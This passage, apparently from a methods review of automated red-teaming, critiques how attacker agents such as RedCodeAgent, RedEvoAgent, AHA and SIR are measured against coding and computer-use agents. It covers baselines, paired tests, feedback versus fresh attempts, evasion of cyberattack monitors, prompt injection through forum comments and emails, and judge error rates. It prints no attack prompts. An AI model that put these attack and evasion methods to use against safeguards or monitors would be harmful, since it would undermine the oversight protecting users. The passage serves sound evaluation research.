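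The 3.8-point lead doesn't isolate the value of choosing tools, because the agent had code substitution and the script didn't. Adding code substitution to GCG raised the agent's success rate by 4.6 points in the experiment that varied the number of tools, so this tool alone could account for the whole lead. The agent could also combine tools in one prompt and use a tool more than once, while the script tried each method once. A fairer script would include code substitution, a few tool combinations, and a few retries.

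Without its memory, RedCodeAgent solved 61.23% of cases, 7.4 points fewer than the script, although it had all the script's methods plus code substitution. It also solved slightly fewer than the two-prompt script, which sends the original prompt and then a GCG version. The agent must therefore have skipped methods that would have worked, or changed the prompts in ways that made them fail. Any benefit RedCodeAgent gets from making its own choices seems to depend on its memory.

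The lengths of the agent's runs give another way to separate tool choice from repeated attempts. Guo's team reports that 91.1% of successful runs took four actions or fewer, counting both tool calls and queries. If longer runs had counted as failures, the success rate would have been about 66%. A script that sends the original prompt, applies GCG and sends the result takes three actions, and it succeeded 62.47% of the time. A script that also applies AmpleGCG and sends that result takes five actions, and it succeeded 63.95% of the time. At a similar number of actions, the agent was ahead by about 2 to 4 points. About 11 points of its 17-point gain over the fixed suite came within four actions, and the other 6 came from longer runs.

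### Which cases each approach missed

The totals don't show whether the agent and the script solved the same cases. Guo and colleagues also report that RedCodeAgent succeeded on 82 cases where all the baseline methods failed. If those baselines are the five methods in the script, the script solved 505 of the 587 cases the agent solved (587 − 82), and the agent missed 51 of the 556 cases the script solved (556 − 505).

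| | Script succeeded | Script failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCodeAgent succeeded | 505 | 82 | 587 |
| RedCodeAgent failed | 51 | 172 | 223 |
| Total | 556 | 254 | 810 |

Together, the two approaches solved 638 cases, or about 79%. A developer who ran only the agent would miss 51 failures that a script that cannot choose tools found. The script probably found most of these with the older tools, since the agent also begins with the original prompt. If the agent solved every case that the original prompt solved, it found only 58 of the 109 extra cases that the script's tools found.

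A paired test uses this table to check whether the agent's lead could be chance. The 505 cases that both solved and the 172 that neither solved don't show which approach is better, so the test ignores them. The two approaches disagree on the other 133 cases. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, with about 66 or 67 going each way. The actual split was 82 to 51, and the difference in standard errors is

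(82 − 51) / √(82 + 51) = 31 / 11.5 ≈ 2.7

A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in a hundred tests. The same lead is only 1.7 standard errors in the usual comparison of two independent samples.

The calculation depends on which methods failed on the 82 cases. Guo's main results also include a sixth method, FlipAttack. If it was among the baselines, all six methods failed on those cases, and there could be others that the agent and FlipAttack solved but the script's five methods did not. Each such case would add one to both sides of the split, so the difference would stay at 31. The evidence would be weaker, though, because there would be more disagreements. It would take more than 50 of these cases to bring the result below two standard errors.

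A more serious problem is that the disagreements are not independent, because an agent that learned one effective wording could win many similar cases in the same scenario. If this dependence doubled the standard error, the test statistic would fall to about 1.3. The test also uses a single run of the agent, and two runs of the seven-tool version differed by 18 cases. The agent's lead over the script is probably real for these cases, but it might not appear in a new set of scenarios.

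Guo's team found 78 cases that only RedCodeAgent solved when the target was the ReAct agent. The team tabulates the script's total only for OpenCodeInterpreter, so there is no matching figure for the cases that RedCodeAgent missed.

### Learning from failure or starting again

RedCodeAgent bases its choices on feedback from earlier attempts. In experiments with equal numbers of attempts, however, attackers with feedback did not do better than attackers that started again each time.

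*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. To test them, the researchers built an automated attacker that had up to ten turns per request. After each turn, it received feedback on whether it had got past the monitor and whether the target had given a harmful answer. The researchers ran the attacker 20 times on each of 100 requests.

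To estimate what ten fresh starts would achieve, the researchers used only the first turn of each run. If *M* of the 20 first turns succeeded, they estimated the chance of at least one success in T independent attempts as

1 − (1 − *M*/20)ᵀ

With one success in 20 and T = 10, this gives the 40% from the earlier example. Across the 100 requests, fresh starts did better than the attacker with feedback at every number of turns above one. The estimate may understate their advantage, because it assigns no chance of success to a request that failed all 20 times, when the true chance may be slightly above zero.

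The researchers then improved the attacker's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%, but fresh starts still did better than the attacker with feedback. Finally, they showed the attacker successful and failed attacks from other runs, somewhat as RedCodeAgent's memory does. This put the attacker with feedback ahead by a negligible margin, which they decided didn't justify the extra resources.

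One explanation is that an attacker with feedback may spend its remaining turns making small changes to a poor first idea, whereas a fresh start might produce a better one. RedCodeAgent's tools could help it avoid this problem because each changes the prompt in a different way.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports the opposite result. Its attacker can query the target repeatedly, reason about the replies and then submit its best attack. This worked better than independent attempts with the same number of queries, and the advantage grew with more queries. The attackers also train with access to the target, so they may have learned to use feedback well, whereas the Gemini researchers gave their attacker only written instructions.

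*Red-TTT* (2026) tests an attacker that changes its own parameters as it learns from each attack. It solved 23% to 69% of the harmful requests that an attacker with fixed parameters had failed to solve in the same number of queries (120), depending on the set of requests. Some of this could be luck, since a second run of the fixed attacker would probably solve a few too. But the fixed attacker's progress was levelling off, while the learning attacker was still finding new successes in later rounds.

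Results in the same paper suggest that the advantage depends on how the attacker divides its queries into rounds. In one ablation, 15 rounds of eight queries, with learning between rounds, succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 49% for 120 independent attempts. Three rounds of 40 queries gave 46%, and 30 rounds of four gave 50%, so learning helped very little on those schedules. Other search methods with fixed parameters did worse than independent attempts, as in the Gemini experiment.

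None of these attackers chooses from a set of attack tools, so the experiments can't show how much tool choice adds. They show that an attacker can use feedback and still do worse than one that starts over each time. The RedCodeAgent experiments therefore need a comparison with independent attempts before the agent's success can be credited to its decisions.

### The missing controls

Three further experiments would help separate the agent's decisions from its other advantages. Guo and colleagues ran none of them.

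An agent with no attack tools would keep the same model, memory, feedback and limit of 35 iterations, but could only reword the prompt itself. It might do well, because in some of the successful runs Guo's team describes, the agent reworded the request without a tool, for example by replacing an adjective that marked a command as dangerous. A language model also rated RedCodeAgent's prompts as slightly less harmful-looking (2.67 on a scale from 0 to 5) than those from the four older tools (2.80 to 2.96). If the agent without tools reached an attack success rate of about 70%, the toolbox would have added very little.

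The closest published comparison, by Zhou and colleagues, is between AutoRedTeamer and PAIR, which has no other attack tools to choose from. AutoRedTeamer did better, but the two systems used different attacker models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

As a baseline, a script would resend each original prompt, unmodified, as many times as the agent may query the target. At temperature 0, this would add almost nothing, so both the script and the agent should also attack the target at the temperature its users would normally have. The 83% result on Llama 2 suggests that repetition alone could be a strong baseline at that temperature, at least against a chatbot.

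The tester would also have to decide what counts as an equal budget. *AutoPI* (2026), which studies attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, argues that equal numbers of attempts are unfair because some attackers use more computing per attempt than others. Its main comparison gives every attacker the same amount of computing, including any training before the attack. The choice could matter for RedCodeAgent because, in the run that Guo's team prints in full, one call to AdvPrompter took about five times as long as a typical query. If the budget were equal time instead of equal queries, the script could resend the original prompt several times for each such call.

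One control picks tools at random, while the agent still writes the prompts and sees the feedback. It should try every tool before repeating one, or it will waste attempts on repeats that even a simple script would avoid. MAJIC and AutoRedTeamer both did far better than versions of themselves that chose at random, but AutoRedTeamer's random version did worse than some single tools, so that version may be too weak a control.

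Shukla and colleagues tested random choice with more than one attempt per prompt. The learning algorithms beat random choice by the widest margin when each prompt got a single attempt. With five different jailbreaks per prompt, the average success rate across 15 models reached as high as 97%, and the learning algorithms still beat random choice, but by a considerably smaller margin.

Repeated attempts can hide the benefit of choosing tools well. In an invented example, a good choice of tool works 80% of the time and a random choice 45%, a gap of 35 points. After five independent attempts, the good chooser succeeds on almost every goal and the random one on 95%, so the gap is only 5 points. Random choice could come close to RedCodeAgent's 72.47% over a full run even if the agent chooses well. The tester should compare the success rates of the agent and random choice after each query, because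 a good chooser's advantage should be largest in the first few attempts.

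## Later tests on newer models and production coding agents

Guo and colleagues ran their main experiments on code agents from 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues retested RedCodeAgent on newer models in the Claude Code and Codex harnesses. They introduced their own competing attacker, RedEvoAgent, in the same experiments.

The three target models were MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B. None comes from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a result for "Claude Code" is for Anthropic's harness running another company's model. The test cases were 280 attack tasks from Agent Security Bench and 148 from AgentHarm, which the team kept out of RedEvoAgent's learning. The attacker was GPT-4o mini, as in the original RedCodeAgent, with up to 20 steps per case, counting each tool call or query as a step.

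### RedCodeAgent under Claude Code

The table compares RedCodeAgent with two baselines that send one query per case, one using the original prompt and the other using FlipAttack, the obfuscation tool. The Agent Security Bench figures are attack success rates. The AgentHarm figures are average scores out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Suite | Target model | Original prompts | RedCodeAgent | Change | FlipAttack alone |
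|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 76.4 | +3.9 | 91.8 |
| Agent Security Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.9 | 90.7 | +6.8 | 94.3 |
| Agent Security Bench | Qwen3.5-35B | 82.8 | 79.6 | −3.2 | 83.9 |
| AgentHarm | MiniMax-M2.5 | 9.2 | 20.9 | +11.7 | 18.6 |
| AgentHarm | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.7 | 37.5 | −10.2 | 67.9 |
| AgentHarm | Qwen3.5-35B | 5.1 | 9.6 | +4.5 | 5.7 |

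RedCodeAgent beat the original prompts in four settings and did worse in two. In Guo's experiments, it had beaten them in all six.

Several of these changes are small enough to be chance. The gain on Agent Security Bench with MiniMax is 11 cases out of 280, or about one standard error. The loss with Qwen is probably even less meaningful, because the Qwen percentages on that suite match a total of 93 cases, not 280, which would make the loss only three cases. The clearest gains are on Agent Security Bench with DeepSeek (about 2.4 standard errors) and on AgentHarm with MiniMax (at least 2.8).

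The 10-point loss on AgentHarm with DeepSeek is at least 1.8 standard errors if the cases are independent, but they aren't fully independent because they consist of four versions of each of 52 tasks. RedCodeAgent's 30-point deficit against FlipAttack in the same setting is far too large to be due to chance.

FlipAttack beat RedCodeAgent in four of the six settings with a single query per case, although it was one of the weakest tools in Guo's experiments. The 2026 models can evidently unscramble a disguised request and carry it out. Poor results against an old target are therefore a weak reason to leave a tool out of a toolbox.

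RedCodeAgent had little room to improve on the original prompts in at least one setting with Codex. On Agent Security Bench with DeepSeek, the original prompts succeeded 97.1% of the time and RedCodeAgent succeeded 98.6% of the time, a gain of four cases. When nearly every plain request in a suite works, attackers of different skill will get similar scores on it.

### How an attacker can do worse than its first prompt

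Because RedCodeAgent is meant to send the original prompt first, it should do at least as well as the fixed suite, apart from random variation in the target's replies. The refusal rates on AgentHarm with DeepSeek suggest that this didn't happen in the new test. The target refused 44.3% of the original prompts, but 67.6% of RedCodeAgent's cases ended in refusal. So in at least 23% of cases, RedCodeAgent ended with a refusal even though the target hadn't refused the original prompt when sent alone.

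One of two likely explanations is that the attacker sometimes applied a tool before trying the original prompt. Guo's rule to try the prompt first is an instruction to a language model, which can fail to follow it.

The other is AgentHarm's partial credit. Suppose the target completes half of a harmful task in response to the original prompt. An attacker that treats this as a failure applies a tool and tries again, and the target refuses. If the tester scores the last reply instead of the best one, the case drops from 0.5 to 0. Zhang's team doesn't specify which reply counted.

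The team concludes instead that retrieving similar past runs did not help in this setting. Memory may not be the cause of the low score, though, because RedEvoAgent without a learned strategy, which retrieves no past runs, scored 34.3 in the same setting, slightly lower than RedCodeAgent. With general advice that the team adapted from RedCodeAgent's instructions, RedEvoAgent scored 40.5. All three versions scored below the original prompts' 47.7, so the cause may be something they share, such as the attacker model or the scoring.

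Zhang and colleagues also don't describe how they rebuilt RedCodeAgent, though the choice of tools matters a great deal in this test. The original had five tools, including GCG, AmpleGCG and AutoDAN. On AgentHarm with DeepSeek, those three scored 37.2, 34.8 and 10.5 when each was used alone, all worse than the unmodified prompts. The original's code substitution tool would also have been of little use, since most AgentHarm tasks aren't about code.

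If the rebuilt RedCodeAgent had only its original tools, its low score mainly shows that those tools are out of date. If it also had FlipAttack, which scored 67.9 on its own, it failed to make good use of that tool, and only then would the low score count against the way RedCodeAgent chooses tools.

Researchers also have less reason to tune a competitor's method than their own. RedEvoAgent studied each target on separate practice cases before the test. It is unclear whether RedCodeAgent could build up its memory on the same cases. A fair re-test would give both attackers the same tools and practice cases, and report how many runs began with the original prompt.

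### Tools without a strategy

A comparison between versions of RedEvoAgent is more controlled, because they use the same seven tools and attacker model and differ only in the written strategy that guides the attacker.

| Suite and model | Harness | Original prompts | FlipAttack alone | Agent, no strategy | Agent, general advice | Agent, learned strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, MiniMax | Claude Code | 72.5 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 93.2 |
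| Agent Security Bench, MiniMax | Codex | 63.2 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 81.3 | 92.8 |
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek | Claude Code | 83.9 | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Agent Security Bench, DeepSeek | Codex | 97.1 | 94.6 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax | Claude Code | 9.2 | 18.6 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| AgentHarm, MiniMax | Codex | 9.4 | 13.3 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 21.7 |
| AgentHarm, DeepSeek | Claude Code | 47.7 | 67.9 | 34.3 | 40.5 | 74.3 |
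| AgentHarm, DeepSeek | Codex | 61.9 | 67.3 | 59.4 | 59.7 | 74.4 |

The learned strategy raised the score in every setting, by an average of 12 points over the agent without one. The largest gain was on AgentHarm with DeepSeek under Claude Code, from 34.3 to 74.3. The agent with the learned strategy made fewer tool calls (2.2 per case, compared with 3.0), so extra attempts don't explain the improvement. General advice helped very little, so the useful part of the strategy must have been its information about the particular target.

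Having attack tools is not enough. Without a strategy, the agent did worse than FlipAttack alone in five of the eight settings, even though FlipAttack was one of its seven tools and it could query the target repeatedly. On average, the agent scored about 6 points lower.

The learned strategy beats FlipAttack by an average of 6 points, a much smaller margin than its lead over the agent without a strategy. On Agent Security Bench with MiniMax under Claude Code, the margin over FlipAttack is only 1.4 points, or four cases. In that setting, a developer who measured all seven tools and then used the best one on every case would have found nearly as many failures without a red-teaming agent.

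The next table sets the component ablation, which Zhang's team ran in the same setting, beside the agent with no strategy and FlipAttack alone.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full RedEvoAgent | 93.2% |
| Without the rule that credits the last tool used | 87.5% |
| Without lessons from practice runs | 85.0% |
| Without measured tool effectiveness | 76.9% |
| No strategy | 77.5% |
| FlipAttack alone | 91.8% |

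Without the measurements, RedEvoAgent did no better than the version with no strategy, so the practice runs and the validation step did not help by themselves. With the measurements but no practice runs, the agent reached 85.0%, which is lower than FlipAttack alone. Even when its instructions ranked the tools, the agent seems to have chosen tools other than the best one often enough to lose some cases.

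The tests don't compare the agent with a fixed script that measures each tool on the training cases, then tries the tools on each test case from best to worst until one works. Such a script would have the same knowledge as the agent and could make as many attempts, but it would make no decisions. On Agent Security Bench with MiniMax, it would score at least FlipAttack's 91.8%, so it would need to gain only 1.4 percentage points to match the agent's 93.2%.

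The agent can also learn a strategy that works less well on new cases. On AgentHarm with MiniMax under Claude Code, RedEvoAgent's last revision of its strategy suited the validation cases better than the test cases. The earlier version scored 28.8, which would have been the best result in that setting by a wide margin, but the final version scored slightly lower than both RedCodeAgent (20.9) and MAJIC (22.6). Zhang's team nevertheless concludes that RedEvoAgent outperformed existing automatic methods in all settings.

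*RedDarwin* reports more favorable results for tools. Its attackers are coding agents that can run and modify a library of 47 original attack programs and improved programs that the system derived from them. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, with ten queries per goal, one coding agent succeeded on 25% of goals without any programs, 50% with the original 47, and 75% with the whole library. On the first query alone, though, the original programs lowered its success rate from 20% to 10%. All these figures are multiples of 5%, so the sample may have been as small as 20 goals, in which case the drop on the first query was a difference of two goals.

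The same researchers also tested some of the programs individually, with fixed settings, on 50 goals. The best one against Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded on 84%. The best result for an agent that could choose freely among the programs was 80% on the same goals. The agent had only ten queries, while a single program may use more. The 84% is also the best result from 16 programs, and the best program could be identified only after testing. As with FlipAttack, the best single method for a target was about as good as an agent choosing among all of them.

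### Fixed suites written by an adaptive attacker

A tester can also let an agent search for attacks once, then save the results as a fixed suite, as *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* does. Its red-teaming agent chooses from more than 200 attack strategies and gets feedback after each failure. The researchers gave it up to ten rounds per goal against one target, an agent running GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. They kept the attacks that worked, reviewed them by hand, and ran the resulting 3,876 unchanged against eight other agents.

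In about half the cases, a malicious user gives the agent instructions directly. In the rest, the user is innocent and the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a tool's description.

| Harness | Model | Success, hidden instructions | Success, malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% |
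| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% |

When the researchers gave agents the same malicious goals as plain requests, almost all refused, and the success rate was close to zero. The gap between plain requests and saved attacks is much wider than in Zhang's experiments, where plain requests often worked. This gap reflects the combined effect of the strategies, the retries and the human selection. The researchers didn't test an attacker that chose strategies at random or used only one, so the results don't show how much the attacking agent's choices contributed.

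The researchers also tracked success by round for goals in customer relationship management. About 37% of attacks worked in the first round, more than 85% within three, and nearly all within ten. Three independent rounds with a 37% chance each would have reached only about 75%, which suggests that the agent learned something from its failures. However, the suite keeps only successful attacks. If the researchers left abandoned goals out of this calculation, the success rate had to end near 100%, and the comparison with independent attempts overstates the agent's advantage.

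Reusing saved attacks also complicates comparisons between targets. With GPT-5.2 as the model and a malicious user, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on the Agents SDK and 38.6% on OpenClaw, another harness. The DTap researchers credit OpenClaw's more secure design. But the red-teaming agent had developed the attacks on the Agents SDK, so the attacks may fit that harness better. This can't explain all the differences in the table, since hidden instructions worked most often on Google's harness, which the red-teaming agent had never attacked. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to run a new search for attacks against OpenClaw.

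Suites of this kind can be hard to outperform. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker called AHA on Claude Code and Codex, each with three models: MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AHA writes a hypothesis about why the target might fail, states what evidence would refute it, and designs an attack to test it. It keeps the hypotheses that several attacks have confirmed. For each new case, it picks one of these and writes a single attack from it, with no feedback or second try.

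Allowing only a single attempt makes this comparison with a fixed suite fairer than most. Mao's team used 90 held-out cases from AgentHazard, which spreads a harmful task over several messages; 56 from AgentDyn, which hides instructions in what the agent reads; and 98 from DTap. The team also sent each suite's published attacks to the same targets and tested five earlier automated attackers. The table averages the results over the three models.

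| Suite | Harness | Published attacks | Best of five earlier attackers | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | Claude Code | 65.2% | 58.5% | 77.4% |
| AgentHazard | Codex | 54.8% | 64.5% | 74.8% |
| AgentDyn | Claude Code | 10.7% | 11.3% | 25.0% |
| AgentDyn | Codex | 5.4% | 6.6% | 20.2% |
| DTap | Claude Code | 48.6% | 41.5% | 47.6% |
| DTap | Codex | 37.1% | 34.7% | 36.7% |

Mao and colleagues emphasise that AHA averaged 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the strongest earlier attacker. The published attacks are a stronger baseline, averaging about 37.0%, which reduces AHA's lead from 14 points to 10. On DTap's cases, even AHA found slightly fewer failures than the attacks that DTap's own agent had written and saved months earlier for a different target.

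Mao's team put the earlier attackers at a disadvantage by taking away their retries. AutoDAN-Turbo, for example, had to write one attack per case from its stored strategies. The comparison therefore shows that what these attackers had saved was less useful than a good fixed suite, but not how they would have done with live feedback.

AHA also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, to run its research, while the earlier attackers used Qwen-3.7-Max to search for attacks. Mao's team reran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. Its average lead over the published attacks across the three suites shrank from 12.8 points to 4.4, and on DTap AHA scored 3 points below them. Much of the advantage over the fixed suites thus seems to come from the model that does the research.

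As with RedEvoAgent, success during learning did not reliably predict success on new cases. AHA includes a critic, a separate agent that reviews the collected explanations every ten rounds. On AgentHazard with MiniMax in Claude Code, removing the critic lowered success by less than 2 points during learning but by nearly 18 points on held-out cases. A team that reports only its attacker's success rate during learning may be measuring how well the attacker has adapted to the practice cases.

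The stored explanations can also help fix the failures they describe. Mao's team used them to write patches for the two harnesses, such as a check that somebody has authorised an action before the agent takes it. The patches lowered the attack success rate on AgentHazard by an average of 41 points across the two harnesses, and brought it about 14 points below the rate under the best of three general defences on the same attacks. A fixed suite can reveal the same failures, but someone still has to work out why they happen.

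### One attempt or ten against computer-use agents

*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a fixed attack with an adaptive one on computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through the screen, mouse, keyboard and terminal. In each of 50 cases, a user asks for help with a software task, and the agent reads a forum thread where the attacker has planted a comment. The attack succeeds only if the agent takes the harmful action and also finishes the user's task.

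The fixed attack inserts each goal into the same urgently worded template. SIR starts with 11 plain-language principles of persuasion and placement and chooses a few for each case. After a failure, it works out what stopped the attack and adds new principles to a library shared across all cases.

| Attack | Attempts per case | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
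| Fixed template | 1 | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| StepJack | 1 | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| MUZZLE | Up to 10 | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| SIR, original principles only | Up to 10 | 34% | 10% | 8% |
| SIR | Up to 10 | 54% | 24% | 28% |

The fixed template succeeded on none of the 50 cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a developer who used only that template would have concluded that the model was immune. SIR succeeded on 14 of the same cases. Part of this gap comes from the template's age and crude wording. StepJack, which divides a harmful goal into harmless-looking steps, also makes only one attempt per case and does not adapt to the target's replies, yet it succeeded on seven cases. Replacing the template with a better fixed attack would therefore have closed half of the gap.

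Extra attempts alone don't explain SIR's results. MUZZLE, which rewrites its planted comment after each failure, also had up to ten attempts. On Opus 4.6 it succeeded on seven cases, one fewer than the fixed template did with a single attempt. But Xiong's team had to adapt MUZZLE, which was built for web agents, so their version may have been weaker than it could be.

The two versions of SIR are the cleanest comparison because both were limited to ten attempts. Adding the principles that SIR learned from its failures produced 10 more successes on Opus 4.6, 7 more on Opus 4.8 and 10 more on Gemini. In the experiment with Gemini's cyberattack monitors, by contrast, fresh starts worked better than an attacker with feedback. SIR had more to learn from, since it could see the target's actions and whatever reasoning the model returned. It could also apply a lesson from one case to all the others,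 whereas most versions of the attacker in the monitor experiment had feedback only within each run.

On Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 16% with the fixed template to 34% with SIR's original principles, but this gain is harder to interpret because the number of attempts also rose from one to ten. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gain to tailoring the attack to the case, arguing that repeating a fixed template would only produce the same comment again. However, the same comment can get a different response because the target's behaviour is partly random. Ten attempts with the fixed template would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra attempts.

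On Opus 4.6, SIR also needed few of its ten attempts. Its 27 successes took an average of 1.2 attempts each, so even allowing for rounding, at least 21 came on the first attempt. The version without learning succeeded in only 17 cases with up to ten attempts. SIR needed more attempts on the newer targets, averaging 3.2 on Opus 4.8 and 2.7 on Gemini.

Xiong's team then stopped SIR from learning further and tested its learned principles on 50 new cases, with one attempt at each and no retries. Success rose from 28% with the original principles to 48% with the learned ones on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8, and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. Because both sets of principles were limited to one attempt per case, the gain must come from the learned principles or from chance.

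With only 50 cases, chance could strongly affect the results. SIR's 24% on Opus 4.8 has a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 37%. The cases also have limited variety. The main experiment combines different harmful goals with just two user tasks, and all 50 new cases use the same third task. In every one of them the attacker writes a forum comment, so a principle that works well there may be useless in an email or a document.

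## How a successful attack is scored

A success rate depends on the judge as well as on the attack. Guo and colleagues scored each of their three suites differently, so a 60% success rate on one isn't equivalent to 60% on another.

| Suite | Judge | What counts as success | What the judge can mistake for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode-Exec | Script | The expected change in the container, or the expected output | The right change or output without the harm |
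| RedCode-Gen | GPT-4o | Malicious code, even if incomplete | Fragments and outlines that do nothing |
| RMCBench | Refusal keywords | Any reply without a listed phrase | Irrelevant, harmless or broken replies |

### Scripts, a model judge and keywords

For a file-deletion task, the RedCode-Exec script first checks whether the file is still at its original path. If the file is gone, the script records a success, whatever the target wrote. If the file is still there, the script searches the target's reply for a refusal phrase and records an execution failure if it finds none.

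Some agents carry out a harmful request and then refuse it. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* reports that this happened often in agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits. A rule that searches for refusal keywords would count such a case as a refusal, even though the harm has already happened.

Scripts can still be wrong. A target that moved the file to another folder would pass the deletion check. Checks on printed output are easier to satisfy by accident, and this may have happened in the remote-control run that Guo and colleagues reproduce in full. The evaluation recorded a success after the program printed the closing message requested in the prompt, but the published code contains only a comment about an interactive shell and no command that starts one.

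On RedCode-Gen, GPT-4o sorts each reply into one of five levels: refusal, irrelevant code, incomplete code, complete but insufficient code, and complete and sufficient code. The last three count as success. Human reviewers agreed with 90.5% of the successes they checked. This figure estimates GPT-4o's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. It doesn't measure how many successes GPT-4o missed, because the reviewers checked only replies that it had scored as successes.

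The judge's typical mistakes were accepting incomplete malicious code and accepting outlines with no working implementation. Calling the first a mistake is odd, because the scoring rules count incomplete code as a success. A stricter rule would presumably have lowered the success rates, but the published totals don't separate the three levels.

The keyword rule for RMCBench is the most lenient because it has no category for a program that fails. But it counts a reply that apologises and then supplies the malware as a refusal, which is too strict.

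### How judge errors change a success rate

Suppose that an attack truly succeeds on a share α of goals. The judge correctly marks some of these as successes, and the share it marks is its true-positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly marks some of the failures as successes, and that share is its false-positive rate (FPR). The correct marks contribute TPR × α to the reported rate and the wrong ones contribute FPR × (1 − α), so the expected attack success rate is

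E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the replies from each. The error rates in the table follow from those figures and the two reported success rates.

| | True success rate | Judge accuracy | TPR | FPR | Reported success rate |
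|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For System B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the kinds of mistake the judge makes, which its overall accuracy does not show.

The same formula shows that judge errors can create a false gain for an attacker only if the error rates differ between the two attacks being compared. If the rates are the same, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which makes a real gain look smaller. With System B's rates, a true gain of 20 points would appear as 12.

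Attack tools are likely to change the judges' error rates. An original prompt often fails with a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise. A rewritten prompt is more likely to fail with half a program or a confused answer, which is harder to judge. Chouldechova's team suggests that nonsense additions like GCG's may lead a target to make up answers that common judges accept as harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests model judges on such replies. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four widely used judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified prompts and 58% on replies from a larger Gemma model.

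The sample was deliberately hard, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This largely excluded the plain refusals that make up most failed attacks, so the judges would do much better on a full set of replies. People labelled 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged replies (78%) as harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) The 78% figure depends heavily on the mix of attacks, one of which made as many as 10,000 attempts per prompt.

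Adding more judges may not help much. For some of the harmful requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

### Whether weaker scoring explains the largest gains

RedCodeAgent's gains fit the number of original prompts that each target refused better than they fit the scoring method. Its two largest gains came against OpenCodeInterpreter on the suites without script checks, where lenient scoring could have inflated the results. But against the ReAct agent, its largest gain came on the script-checked suite, so the scoring method alone can't explain both patterns.

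The published refusal rates also give a rough estimate of the success rate under a keyword rule on the other two suites. The last column counts every case that did not end in a refusal as a success.

| Target | Suite | Gain as published (points) | Gain if every non-refusal counted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Exec | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| ReAct agent | RedCode-Exec | 19.3 | 8.4 |
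| OpenCodeInterpreter | RedCode-Gen | 49.7 | 56.1 |
| ReAct agent | RedCode-Gen | 15.9 | 31.9 |

Lenient scoring can understate or overstate an attacker's advantage. On RedCode-Exec, the lenient rule would have more than halved the gains, because the original prompts would have received credit for all the programs that crashed or ran without doing harm. On RedCode-Gen, it would have doubled the gain against the ReAct agent.

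The human check allows a rough correction to the RedCode-Gen results. The correction assumes that 9.5% of RedCodeAgent's reported successes were false and that all successes from the original prompts were real, which is the least favourable assumption for the agent. Its gain over the original prompts would then fall from 50 points to 44 against OpenCodeInterpreter and from 16 to 8 against the ReAct agent.

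The 51-point gain on RMCBench is less certain. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, only about 44% of the compliant replies to what appear to be the same requests led to a program that ran. If the same proportion held in the RedCodeAgent experiment, the gain would be about 23 points, which would still be large.

A better test would score the same saved replies with several judges. Erez, Hofman and colleagues did this in *When Scanners Lie* (2026) with Garak, an open-source tool that attacks language models and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules. They collected about 23,000 replies from three models and compared Garak's default scorers with a model judge. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of them.

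Erez's team compared the rule-based default scorers and a model judge against a second model, which served as the reference. Across the 22 categories, the default scorers matched the reference 72% of the time and the model judge matched it 89% of the time. In the malware category, the default scorer matched it 20.7% of the time, while three model judges ranged from 86% to 96%. The default scorers did better than the model judge in four categories. The reference itself agreed with a human on 93% of 200 replies.

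### False successes under repeated attempts

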